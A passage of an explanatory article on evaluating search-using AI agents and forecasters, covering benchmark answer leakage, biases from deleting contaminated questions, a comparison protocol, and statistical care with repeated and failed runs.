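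El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. This is close to a worst case, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaked pages without the clean ones around them.

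Removing pages with later information helps only partly because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, today's search engine ranks old pages using today's knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if every page were old, the choice of pages would still reflect the pandemic.

Deleting leaked pages can also make a forecaster look too good. Suppose a 2019 article predicted that a meal-kit company would do well, and the newspaper added a note in 2022 that the company had closed. A filter that detects the note removes the whole article, along with the optimistic prediction that would have misled a forecaster in 2019. The remaining evidence is more accurate than what people had at the time.

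Saved copies of pages from before the cut-off solve the problem of later edits, provided the search tool doesn't use later knowledge to rank them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead checks the date of each claim in the model's reasoning, so that only verified claims can support the forecast. In tests on 2,769 forecasts, combining this checking with search kept leakage low and accuracy high better than either did alone. The checking can also catch facts the model remembers from training, which page filters can't.

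### Deleting contaminated questions can change the ranking

Dropping questions whose answers have leaked can bias the evaluation, because leaks don't occur at random. A hard question may take more searches, and each search is another chance to find a copy of the test.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Without leaked answers, agent A would answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, and agent B would answer 90% and 50%. B is better, by 74% to 66% overall. But suppose A's search tool finds leaked answers to 20 of the hard questions, and B's finds none.

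| Treatment of the 20 leaked questions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80% | 74% |
| Delete them from A's score only | 75% | 74% |
| Delete them from both scores | 75% | 80% |
| Block the leak and run them again | 66% | 74% |

Only the rerun recovers both agents' scores. Deleting the questions only for A still wrongly ranks A above B, because A's remaining questions are easier. Deleting them for both agents restores the correct order but shrinks B's lead from eight points to five, because B's advantage was on hard questions.

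The medical results suggest that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on all the questions with accuracy on those whose search results showed no sign of the benchmark, such as its name in a web address. On MedMCQA, accuracy was 87.3% on all questions and 90.2% on these clean ones. Removing contamination should not raise an agent's score, so the clean questions were probably easier.

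On 149 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the difference went the other way, with the score falling from 24.8% to 20.8%. This matches the paper's headline claim that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. But the agent retrieved the answer for only three of these questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without those answers, they added only 2 points. The detector may have missed some leaks, but part of the 4-point difference probably comes from comparing different questions.

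### A protocol for comparing agents

The following procedure puts these controls together:

1. Choose the cases from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Write down the scoring rule, the main comparison and the size of difference that would matter.
2. Run every agent on every case without search, then with all the necessary documents supplied. These runs measure what each model remembers and how well it uses evidence.
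3. Run every agent on the same saved collection, with the same search tool, page length and search limit. If possible, repeat this with a second search tool.
4. Run every agent on the live web, on the same days and from the same location. Use one shared search engine, then let each product use its own.
5. Block known copies of the test for all agents and check the logs for others. If one agent finds a leaked answer, block that page and rerun the question for all of them.
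6. Repeat each run several times and compare the agents case by case.
7. Report every excluded case and failed run, by agent and by reason.

The saved and live conditions measure different things, so the evaluator shouldn't average their scores. If agent A wins on the saved collection and agent B wins with its own search engine, A may be better at using the same evidence while B's product gives users better results. If A also wins when both agents use the same live engine, B's own engine is the likely reason for its success.

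Comparing agents case by case helps prevent a common error, which is overstating the evidence that one is better. Suppose agents A and B each answer the same 100 questions once. Both are right on 55, both are wrong on 25, only A is right on 14, and only B is right on 6, so A leads by 69% to 61%. As in the swap test, only the 20 questions on which they differ matter, and two equally good agents would split them at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. This eight-point lead is therefore weak evidence that A is better. The same proportions on 400 questions would be very hard to attribute to luck.

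Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary. With three runs in each arm, Odmark and colleagues estimated that retrieval improved the repair of one processor fault by 17 points. The estimate fell to 9 points with 20 runs and to −3 with 40. Scores for this fault varied so much that the difference between two three-run averages had a standard error of about 13 points. Repeated runs don't make up for having few cases, though, since a hundred runs on one meal-kit company give a precise estimate for that company only.

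Evaluators should be as careful about excluding questions as about scoring them. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Perplexity's deep research agent returned no answer to 121 of the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* because of technical errors, while its simpler Sonar Pro agent had no such failures. Dropping the 121 questions assumes that they were no harder than the others, but long and difficult searches may be more likely to time out. Counting them all as wrong and then all as right gives scores 4.8 points apart. Han and colleagues mention two well-known models that are only 2.2 points apart on this test, so the treatment of failed runs could decide which agent appears to win. The evaluator should report both scores, along with the score on the questions that every agent completed.
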